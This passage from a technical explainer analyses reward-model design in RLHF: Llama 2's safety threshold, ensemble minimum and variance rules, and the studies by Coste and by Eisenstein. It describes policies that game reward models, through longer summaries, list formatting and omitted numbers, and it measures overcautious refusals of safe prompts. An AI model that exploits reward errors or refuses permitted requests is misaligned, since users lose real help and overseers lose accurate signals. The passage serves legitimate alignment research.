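Training had two stages. The first fitted the 19 ratings by linear regression on top of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose weights stayed fixed. The second trained only the gating network, using ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss. The network learned from these pairs how much each rating should matter for each kind of prompt, so nobody had to decide which prompts were risky.

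The formula is linear in the ratings once the prompt is fixed, so the tilts still multiply, even though it looks more complicated than Llama 2's switch. The weights vary smoothly with the prompt's representation. Because a softmax never outputs exactly zero, no rating drops out completely the way helpfulness does on Meta's tagged prompts.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0 in mid-2024, while the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. On the safety questions alone, the scores were 92.2 and 87.8, but ArmoRM did slightly worse on easy chat questions, at 96.9 against 99.4. The models differ in training data and the 19 ratings as well as the gating, so it's hard to know how much the gating contributed. RewardBench also tests only the reward models, not policies trained on them. On any one prompt, a smooth weighting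 is still a weighted sum, so it can't set a minimum level of safety.

### The threshold breaks the product form

Meta's second gate can set such a minimum, because it depends on the answer. On an untagged prompt, the two-by-two test from the previous section gives a simple result. If both safety levels are below 0.15, the reward is the safety score alone and the interaction is zero. If both are above, the reward is the helpfulness score alone and the interaction is again zero. If they lie on opposite sides, the interaction equals the whole difference in helpfulness. With safety levels of 0.10 and 0.20 and helpfulness levels of 0.20 and 0.90, it is

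$$0.90 - 0.10 - 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.70,$$

or 7 units of log-odds at $\beta = 0.1$.

Whether this helps depends on where the threshold falls among the answers the model might give. Scoring the four answers on helpfulness alone would give the full instructions a probability of 60% and the borderline ones 37%. The gate nearly eliminates the full instructions, but their probability goes to the borderline instructions, the next most helpful answer that passes. The two unsafe answers together fall only from 97% to 92%. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 also blocks the borderline instructions and gives the partial answer 97%.

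Touvron and colleagues report real scores that show the same pattern. They asked models trained with different amounts of safety data for spicy jokes to use at a comedy roast. Applying the rule to four of the example answers gives the last two columns.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward, untagged | Reward, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting jokes with a disclaimer, first set | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
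| Insulting jokes with a disclaimer, second set | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Refusal, then some mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Refusal with general advice | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

The two sets of insults are similar, and a human reader might well rate them the same, but one gets the lowest reward in the untagged column and the other gets the highest.

Prompt offsets could push answers to either side of Meta's threshold, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score of −1.73. Meta had some protection against this because it also trained the safety model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, using an extra loss term. This helps to fix the level of the scores. With the extra term, the share of unsafe answers scoring below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Meta also checked that both reward models' average scores rose with human ratings on a seven-point scale. This is reassuring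 about the average prompt but doesn't rule out offsets on particular ones.

### More safety can lower the reward

The rule can lower an answer's reward when the answer becomes safer, which looks like a mistake. If an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.14, it fails the threshold and its reward is its safety score, 0.14. A slightly safer version, with the same helpfulness score and a safety score of 0.16, passes the threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score, 0.05. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy makes the less safe version about 2.5 times as likely as the safer one.

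This rule isn't *monotone*, meaning that improving one score can lower the reward. When an answer's safety score crosses the threshold, its reward changes from about 0.15 to its helpfulness score, so the reward falls if the helpfulness score is under 0.15. Minimums and weighted sums with positive weights are monotone, as is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, which OpenAI later used for GPT-5.

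Few useful answers score this low on helpfulness, but refusals do. The Llama 2 paper includes several refusals to say what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like, with helpfulness scores from 0.07 to 0.11. Suppose a refusal to a dangerous but untagged request scores 0.07 on helpfulness and 0.95 on safety. It would earn 0.07, less than an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.10. In the four-answer example, the refusal and the full instructions both earn 0.10.

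The flaw matters most when a prompt should have been tagged but wasn't, and no answer is both safe and helpful. If a safe and reasonably helpful answer exists, it outscores every answer that fails the threshold, so training doesn't favor failing answers. An easy fix is to subtract 0.15 from the raw score of every failing answer. Those scores would all become negative, so no failing answer could beat a passing one. Without this fix, raising the threshold makes the flaw worse. With a threshold of 0.5, a failing answer could earn up to 0.5, more than many mediocre but harmless answers.

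### What the threshold lets through

Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 using its safety test set, where 89% of the answers flagged at that threshold were unsafe (precision) and 55% of the unsafe answers were flagged (recall). On untagged prompts, the rule would have scored the other 45% of unsafe answers on helpfulness alone.

In 18% of the comparisons in the safety data, one answer was safe and the other unsafe. In 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. About 44% of all answers were therefore unsafe. If the test set has the same mix, 1,000 answers include 440 unsafe ones. The threshold flags 242 of these, along with about 30 safe answers. The remaining 198 unsafe answers make up 27% of everything that passes.

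One of the paper's own examples of the unsafe responses that training was meant to prevent would pass the safety threshold. The answer explains how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and it scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.21 if the prompt is tagged, but 0.98, close to the maximum, if it isn't.

The test set consists of prompts written to provoke unsafe answers, which are the prompts Meta would be most likely to tag. The threshold matters only on untagged prompts, where both error rates could be different. Unsafe answers are presumably much rarer there, which lowers precision. If only 1% of answers were unsafe and the error rates were the same as on the test set, about nine flags in ten would be false alarms. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since ordinary answers to ordinary questions should get higher safety scores than safe answers to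 hostile questions.

A low threshold makes some sense as a backup to the tag. A good answer that is wrongly flagged loses nearly all of its reward, and a threshold of 0.15 keeps such errors rare. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught about 90% of the unsafe test answers, but the paper doesn't give the precision at that threshold. The weakness of 0.15 is that training steers the model toward the unsafe answers it misses. Among unsafe answers to an untagged prompt, the highest rewards go to very helpful ones whose safety scores are just above 0.15.

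### Safety and false refusals in the finished model

Llama 2-Chat was fairly safe by Meta's own measurements. Three human raters judged each answer to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were comparable to or lower than those of the other models tested. The 34-billion-parameter version and Falcon, an open model, both had violation rates of around 4%, although Falcon tended to write only a sentence or two and was less helpful. Touvron and colleagues warn that their content standards probably favour their own models.

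Meta also compared two intermediate versions, one trained with adversarial prompts during RLHF and one without. The adversarial prompts raised safety scores on the safety test set, while helpfulness scores on the helpfulness test set held steady. This is encouraging, but the scores came from Meta's own reward models, and a policy optimised against a reward model will tend to score highly on it.

To measure false refusals, Meta trained six models on the same helpfulness data and between 0% and 100% of its safety data. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the refusal rate never exceeded 0.05%, or eight cases. On 210 borderline prompts that sounded dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, the rate rose from 15% to 27% as the safety data increased.

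In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found much higher rates with a test built for this purpose. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds or where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. They classified every answer by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, where the model objects but also answers.

| Model | Safe questions, full refusal | Safe questions, partial refusal | Unsafe questions, full refusal |
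|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |

Meta's original system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, told the model at some length to avoid harmful content. Meta dropped it after criticism, including from Röttger and colleagues. Even without it, the model fully refused 60% of the questions that were safe because of their context. For example, it wouldn't help a user beat their partner at checkers, though it would explain how to build a weapon in Minecraft. GPT-4 refused unsafe questions just as reliably with far fewer mistakes on safe ones, so that reliability didn't require as much caution as Llama 2-Chat showed.

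The evidence doesn't establish that the tagged branch, which rewards only safety, caused the false refusals. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals by more than half without changing the model's weights or the reward rule used to train them. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the model reacts to words like "kill" because those words appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during training, but couldn't check because Meta hasn't published the data. Meta also fine-tuned the model on answers the model had written under instructions to be safe and responsible, and found that this could itself cause false refusals.

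Meta's experiment with the six models is even less informative about the switch. It varied the amount of safety data, and its description refers to the supervised fine-tuning procedure, so those models may never have trained on the combined reward. One of the resulting false refusals also doesn't fit the theory. Asked to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and go out for a slice, the model trained on all the safety data declined. Its answer scored 0.70 on safety and 0.04 on helpfulness. The model trained on a quarter of the safety data accepted, and its answer scored 0.74 on safety and 0.91 on helpfulness. The switch would have given the second answer a higher reward with or without the tag.

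A clean test of the switch would train two models from the same starting point, with the same reward models, prompts and penalty, but replace the switch with a weighted sum in one of them. Neither paper reports such a test. The four-answer example shows what the rule encourages, and Llama 2-Chat's behaviour is consistent with that, but several other explanations also fit.

### Later Llama models

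For Llama 3, Meta paid more attention to measuring false refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) weighs them against the violation rate, so that a model can't look good just by declining. Meta built sets of borderline prompts for this, including a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. The borderline and adversarial prompts together numbered more than 4,000 for each capability or language.

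Meta also kept some form of rejection sampling. Wang and colleagues' review of earlier work for ArmoRM lists Llama 3 among the models that trained on their own highest-ranked answers. A ranking error like the one at Llama 2's threshold would still matter when selecting those answers.

In an outside test, *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that Llama 3.3 refused 5.4% of 340 safe prompts. This is far lower than Llama 2-Chat's 38% or 14%, but those rates came from different prompts. In the same test, models that refused few safe prompts also tended to refuse fewer unsafe ones.

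## Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models

On untagged prompts, Llama 2's threshold relied on a single safety model, so an unsafe answer that this model scored as safe could receive nearly the maximum reward. One remedy is to train several reward models for the same purpose, a *reward ensemble*, and give each answer the lowest of their scores, $\min_i r_i(x,y)$. This is the same formula as the minimum of helpfulness and safety, but here it prevents one model's mistakenly high score from setting the reward when another model scores the answer lower.

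When the scores measure different goals, a low score describes the answer. A refusal gets 0.10 for helpfulness because it doesn't help, and a better reward model would agree. When all the scores estimate the same quality, a low score among high ones means that at least one model is wrong. If every member of the ensemble were perfect, their scores would be identical, and the minimum, the mean and any single score would all give the same policy. The ensemble minimum therefore affects training only through the members' errors. (As with any minimum, the developer has to align the models' prompt offsets first.)

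### One member's mistake

Suppose five reward models score a sound answer at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and a flawed answer at 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 and 0.4. The fourth model has badly overrated the flawed answer, perhaps because it is long or sounds confident. The flawed answer has the higher mean, at 1.2 against 1.0. If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy under the mean makes the flawed answer 7.4 times as likely as the sound one. The sound answer has the higher minimum, at 0.9 against 0.4, so the ideal policy under the minimum makes it 148 times as likely as the flawed one. Raising the fourth model's score for the flawed answer to 400 would not change this result.

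Such mistakes may be rare among the reference policy's answers, but training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly by mistake. The minimum blocks a mistake of this kind unless every member makes it. If each of five members had a 20% chance of badly overrating a given answer, and the chances were independent, all five would do so about once in 3,000 cases. (Real ensembles are less reliable than this, because their members often share the same errors.)

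The median would also have chosen the sound answer, by 1.0 to 0.5. With five members, the median can withstand two mistakes in either direction. The minimum can withstand four overestimates, but a single underestimate can make a good answer lose.

### A penalty on disagreement

The minimum also lowers the score of answers on which the members merely disagree. Suppose each of the five scores equals the answer's true quality $\mu$ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $F$ for the cumulative distribution of a score and $f$ for its density. The minimum is above $z$ only if all five scores are, which has probability $(1-F(z))^5$. Differentiating gives the density of the minimum, $5f(z)(1-F(z))^4$, and its average is

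$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i r_i\big] = \int z \cdot 5f(z)\big(1-F(z)\big)^4\,dz \approx \mu - 1.16\,\sigma.$$

So with five members, the minimum is on average the true quality minus about 1.16 standard deviations. The penalty grows slowly with the size of the ensemble, from 0.56 standard deviations for two members to 1.54 for ten. Errors with a different distribution change these numbers only a little. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020), which takes the minimum of several value estimates in general reinforcement learning, gives an upper limit on the average penalty of $(N-1)\sigma/\sqrt{2N-1}$ for $N$ independent estimates, or 1.33 standard deviations for five.

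The penalty affects the ideal policy only when the members' disagreement, $\sigma$, differs between answers, because a constant penalty cancels. For two equally good answers with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5, the minimum is 0.35 higher on average for the less disputed one. At $\beta = 0.1$, that difference adds 3.5 to the log-odds of the less disputed answer over the other, which multiplies the odds by about 33. If disagreement is greatest on answers unlike those in the training data, the minimum discourages the policy from moving towards such answers.

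The minimum is also noisier than the mean. With five independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the minimum has a standard deviation of $0.67\sigma$ and the mean has one of $0.45\sigma$. The mean therefore ranks answers better if the errors are unbiased and equally large for all answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports averaging theoretically. It proves that the gains from training on a reward model carry over to the true reward when the two are close, and derives how fast the average of an ensemble converges as members are added.

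### Subtracting the variance

A developer can also penalise disagreement directly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean with two cautious rules. They call the minimum *worst-case optimisation*, and the other rule, *uncertainty-weighted optimisation*, subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

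Here $k$ is the number of members, $\bar r$ is their mean score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table adds an unusual but very good third answer, which one member underrates.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
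| Flawed | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0, 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.004 | 0.22 |
| Unusual | 2.0, 1.7, 1.6, 1.4, 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.484 | 1.42 |

The variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the most sensible ranking of the three rules. It puts the unusual answer first and the flawed one last, whereas the minimum puts the sound answer ahead of the unusual one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is slightly too weak, and the flawed answer still ranks above the sound one. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores, while taking the minimum doesn't require choosing a parameter like this.

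The variance penalty also allows a policy to gain some reward by exploiting a single member. Suppose four members agree and the fifth scores an answer $h$ points higher. The mean rises by $0.2h$ and the variance is $0.16h^2$, so the reward changes by $0.2h - 0.16\lambda h^2$. This is positive for small $h$ and reaches its maximum of $0.0625/\lambda$ at $h = 0.625/\lambda$. One member's mistake can therefore add as much as 0.625 to the reward when $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.125 when $\lambda = 0.5$, but adds nothing if the ensemble uses the minimum.

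Beyond that maximum, a higher score from one member lowers the reward, so the rule isn't monotone. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10 gets −3.7, while an answer with five scores of 1 gets 1. The rule ranks the second answer higher even though no member does. This can be reasonable if a score of 10 is a sign of an error in the reward model, but the rule will also penalise an answer whose special merit only one member detects.

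The uncertainty estimate doesn't have to come from an ensemble's variance. For best-of-n, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) picks the answer with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty about that answer.

### The experiment of Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues were the first to test ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. The starting model wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. In the main runs, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels, because human annotators disagree with each other about that often.

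They trained five small reward models on the resulting data, each with 44 million parameters in the main runs. The five differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. A developer couldn't have picked the safest of the five by validation loss. In one comparison, the model with the highest loss didn't overoptimise at all, while some with lower losses did.

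The best-of-n experiments went up to $n = 12{,}500$, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. All three rules improved the final gold score over the average for single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score under the mean peaked and then declined, but the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation.

The win rates show smaller differences. With noisy labels and $n = 12{,}500$, the gold model preferred the mean's answers to those of a single reward model 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Almost all of the benefit in this test came from having five models rather than from combining them cautiously.

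Taking the minimum or penalizing variance made more difference with PPO, which ran for 3,000 steps. With the smallest reward models, of 7 million parameters, policies trained on the ensemble's mean score won 50.8% of comparisons with policies trained on a single reward model. Policies trained on the minimum won 57.9% and those trained with the variance penalty won 59.0%, although the standard deviations were about 3.5 percentage points.

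In PPO, taking the minimum or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, which barely lowered the gold score. A single reward model needed $\beta = 0.2$, which made the final policy considerably worse. The ensemble mean was in between and did best at $\beta = 0.1$ with noisy labels. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the ensembles with the small penalty stayed stable.

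The paper also tracks disagreement during PPO, which gives some direct evidence about the mechanism. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximised their mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. So training on the mean did move the policy towards answers that the members disagreed about.

In one sample answer, a policy trained on a single reward model correctly named the airport closest to Seattle, but then kept repeating that it was a major hub for several airlines. The policy trained on the minimum gave a shorter and more varied answer, but put the airport 43 miles from the city, about three times the actual distance. Taking the minimum removed the repetition, which is a symptom of overoptimisation, but couldn't add knowledge that the policy lacked.

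Four members worked about as well as five, and clearly better than three. Larger reward models and more data also helped, and using an ensemble added to those gains. The main drawback is the compute needed to run several reward models on every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this compute by having the members share one network, with a separate final layer for each, and takes the minimum of their outputs.

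All of this evidence comes from small models with an artificial judge. Coste and colleagues called for tests on other datasets and larger language models.

### One formula for all three rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like three unrelated choices. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula. Imagine an opponent who wants to make an answer look bad by choosing how much weight $q_i$ to put on each member's score. The opponent pays a KL penalty for departing from equal weights. The worst result it can achieve is

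$$\tilde r = \min_q\Big\{\sum_i q_i r_i + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{equal weights})\Big\} = -\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

The opponent's best weights are proportional to $\exp(-r_i/\beta)$, by the same argument that gives the ideal policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. When $\beta$ is very large, the opponent keeps the weights nearly equal, so the result approaches the mean. As $\beta$ goes to zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, so the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

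Exponentiating $\tilde r/\beta$ gives the harmonic mean of the members' tilts. Taking the minimum score instead gives the smallest tilt, and averaging the scores gives the geometric mean of the tilts. Of the three, only the geometric mean is a product with one factor per member.

A harmonic mean of $k$ positive numbers is at most $k$ times the smallest, so $\tilde r$ is at most $\beta\log k$ above the minimum. For five members, this bound is 0.16 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.016 at the $\beta = 0.01$ that Coste and colleagues used. If the opponent's $\beta$ is the same as the policy's, the formula gives almost the same reward as the minimum at realistic penalties. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity but point out that they play different roles and needn't match.

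The variance version behaves very differently from the exact formula when $\beta$ is small. In the five-score example with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1/(2\beta) = 5$, both give the sound answer 0.98. The exact formula gives the flawed answer 0.50, but the variance penalty gives it −8.6, although no member scored it below 0.4. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same relation gives $\lambda = 50$, whereas Coste and colleagues used values of 0.1 and 0.5.

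Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that no weighting of the members can justify a reward below the lowest score. They still recommend the variance formula as the default, because a small ensemble gives little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. The recommendation seems risky when $\beta$ is small and one member's score is far from the rest, which is the situation an ensemble is supposed to handle.

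The advice on when to use each rule is more persuasive. The mean is enough when a strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy. The minimum suits a developer who thinks the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, and the variance penalty suits roughly symmetric errors. The argument is theoretical, with no policies trained to test it.

### The minimum of the members' policies

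Each member of an ensemble can also be a language model instead of a reward model. In the method of Barla and colleagues, each member $\pi_\ell$ learns from its own part of the preference data, and an estimated factor $e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$ stands in for its unknown normaliser. The combined policy is then

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \min_\ell\, \pi_\ell(y|x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

This is the pointwise minimum of the members' policies, each rescaled by its own correction, with the result normalised to sum to one.

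An answer has to be common under every member to be common in the final policy. For example, two members with equal corrections might both give a sound answer 50% of the time. The first gives flawed answer A 45% of the time and flawed answer B 5%, and the second does the reverse. The pointwise minimum is 50%, 5% and 5%, which adds up to 60%. After normalising, the sound answer gets 83% and each flawed answer gets 8%. Averaging the two implied rewards would give the sound answer only 62.5%.

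Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for this policy. It says how far $\pi_{\text{out}}$ can fall short of any comparison policy $\pi_c$, measured by the penalised objective with the true reward. The shortfall is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $N$ is the number of labelled comparisons and

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \frac{\pi_c(y|x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x)}$$

measures how well the data cover the answers that $\pi_c$ gives. If $\pi_c$ always gives the same answer and that answer makes up 10% of the data, then $C = 10$. The corresponding guarantee for ordinary direct preference optimisation depends on the worst value of $C$ over all policies, including policies that favour answers nobody ever labelled. An ordinary method may overrate one of those answers by accident. The minimum makes this unlikely, because all the members would have to overrate it.

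The proof has demanding assumptions:

- The prompts and answers form a finite table, and the model can set the probability of each answer separately.
- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards in a bounded range.
- The members learn from separate, evenly divided parts of the data, with a loss function that makes each of them slightly cautious.
- The ensemble has at least $3.5\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$ members, where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and answers and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.

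With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 possible answers and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to 84 members. The bound on the shortfall also grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, which is enormous for a language model. So the theorem explains why the minimum resists overoptimisation in a simplified setting, but it doesn't give a useful number for a real chat model. Barla and colleagues call extending the theorem beyond finite tables their most important open problem.

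In practice, far fewer members were enough. The experiments used three for a Llama model and two for models with 7 billion parameters. With ordinary direct preference optimisation, the win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, whereas with the token-by-token minimum it rose and levelled off. At its best, the Llama policy trained with this minimum won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation.

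Adding more members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member had less data to learn from. Coste and colleagues avoided this problem by training every member on all the data, after noting that reward models trained on less data perform worse. But their members therefore differ less from one another, and taking the minimum relies on those differences.

### The cost of caution

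Taking the minimum can discard a good answer, as the unusual answer in the table shows. Four members scored it higher than any member scored the sound answer, but the fifth member's 0.8 put it second. Coste and colleagues mention this risk, though in their runs the minimum matched or beat a single reward model at every KL penalty they tried.

A later comparison was less favourable to ensembles. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that an ensemble penalises too broadly, because it lowers the rewards of familiar answers as well as unfamiliar ones. Their method, BSPO, predicts each token's probability with a model of the reward model's training data. It gives tokens with a probability below one in 10,000 the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. Their measurements support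 the focus on unfamiliar tokens. In one run, their reward model agreed with a gold model on 76% of comparisons involving answers without such tokens, but on only 58% of those involving answers with them.

Dai and colleagues tested BSPO against five baselines, including the minimum and the variance penalty, each applied to four reward models that differed only by seed. Most of the baselines still overoptimised when judged by a gold model, and BSPO reached the highest gold score. Answers grew almost to the maximum length under the variance penalty, as they did with a single reward model. Answers were shorter under the minimum, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the minimum being more conservative.

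A second experiment used real preference data for training, and GPT-4o judged the results. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model.

| Training reward | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

With a single reward model, the policy ended up worse than it started, even though its measured reward kept rising. Taking the minimum prevented that decline, but the final policy was barely better than the starting model. BSPO's developers reported these results without error bars, so the difference between 53.2% and 51.8% could be noise. The final gap of almost ten points between the minimum and BSPO is less likely to be noise.

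BSPO gives even an excellent answer the lowest value if the answer contains a token that was very unlikely given the training data, regardless of how the reward model scores the rest. An ensemble would accept that answer if all its members scored it highly.

More caution isn't always safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies models that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue training on their own answers. It finds that staying closer to the reference policy in the first stage can increase reward hacking in the second when the policy exploits reward errors on unfamiliar answers. This contradicts developers' common assumption that staying closer makes the second stage safer.

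## Ensembles whose members share the same errors

Taking the minimum score across an ensemble can't block a mistake that every member makes. The members that Coste and colleagues trained could easily share mistakes because they differed only in the random seed of the last training stage. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied an earlier stage and measured how much that helped.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

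A reward model is usually pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of text each model saw. The team then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A *pretrain ensemble* contains five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a *finetune ensemble* contains five that share a pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

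They used three tasks:

- **TL;DR:** summarising Reddit posts, with human preferences between summaries.
- **Helpfulness:** writing an assistant's next reply in a conversation, with human preferences between replies.
- **XSum/NLI:** summarising a document without getting its facts wrong. These reward models learned from labels on single examples.

On the first two tasks, the team used the centring penalty described earlier, with a weight of 0.01, to align the members' prompt offsets. The third task needed no correction.

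The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models agreed with the human preferences on 71.4% of TL;DR pairs on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with the same pretraining seed scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the highest score to the same one only 43% of the time. For two models with different pretraining seeds, the figure was 26%.

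On average, a model gave the summary it rated highest a score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed gave that summary 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds gave it 2.35. If 2.35 is the fairest score, the model overrated the summary by 0.53, and models with the same pretraining seed repeated about half of that error.

### Reranking results

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles that score an answer by the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus one standard deviation of their members' rewards. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, judged the results. The table shows how often the answer picked by each ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models beat an answer from the reference policy.

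| Rule | TL;DR, best of 64, finetune | TL;DR, best of 64, pretrain | Helpfulness, best of 32, finetune | Helpfulness, best of 32, pretrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble beat a single reward model, which averaged 85.3% on TL;DR and 77.9% on Helpfulness. The mean did best in all four columns, and the minimum was at or near the bottom. The minimum beat the mean only with the smallest members on TL;DR, by 72.7% to 72.1%. Pretrain ensembles beat finetune ensembles under every rule. On TL;DR, but not on Helpfulness, even the weakest rule on a pretrain ensemble beat the best rule on a finetune ensemble.

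### Reinforcement-learning results

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from the reference policy than reranking did, and the choice of seeds mattered more than it did in reranking. The table gives T5-XXL's average score for policies trained on Helpfulness, and the ensembles in it used the mean.

| Training reward | 220M members, β = 0.1 | 220M members, β = 0.05 | 220M members, β = 0.025 | 3B members, β = 0.025 |
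|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 | 2.32 |
| Finetune ensemble | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 | 2.48 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 | 2.55 |

With the strongest of these penalties, the three rewards gave similar policies. As the penalty weakened, the policies trained on small members overoptimised, and at $\beta = 0.025$ the finetune ensemble had lost nearly all its gains while the pretrain ensemble kept most of them. Subtracting the standard deviation, a more cautious rule, didn't make up for the finetune ensemble's lack of variety. It raised that ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 and lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. The reinforcement-learning results don't include the minimum, which the team found worse overall.

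T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had answers compared by PaLM-2 too, a language model that wasn't trained on that data. Its comparisons also favoured the ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning than T5-XXL's scores did. This is a reason to be cautious about any experiment whose "gold" judge was trained on the same preferences as the reward models.

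On XSum/NLI, ensembles helped only a little, and varying the pretraining seeds made hardly any difference. The team guesses that every reward model for factual accuracy gives higher scores to very short summaries.

### The exploits that members shared

To look for shared errors, the team trained policies on the mean of a pretrain ensemble and on each of its members alone, using reward models with 770 million parameters. They found five habits that the ensemble failed to prevent:

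- On Helpfulness, about half of the replies became lists. In the preference data, about 8% of replies were lists, among both the preferred and the rejected ones.
- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length. Human raters had preferred slightly longer summaries, but none close to this long.
- TL;DR summaries also copied more of the original post. The longest sequence of characters they shared with it doubled.
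- On XSum/NLI, summaries became much shorter.
- XSum/NLI summaries also left out numbers, since a summary without figures has fewer facts to get wrong.

The evidence is weakest for the lists. Only three of the five members pushed their own policies to about 50% lists, and three members can outweigh two in a mean. A minimum might have limited the lists if the other two members scored them lower, but the team tested only the mean. For summary length and missing numbers, all the members' policies moved in the same direction, so a minimum would probably have failed too.

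Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensemble members tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, and much less about answers far from anything in their training data. Reinforcement learning can push a policy toward those distant answers, where all the members extrapolate the same wrong trend.

### Why no rule over the scores can find a shared error

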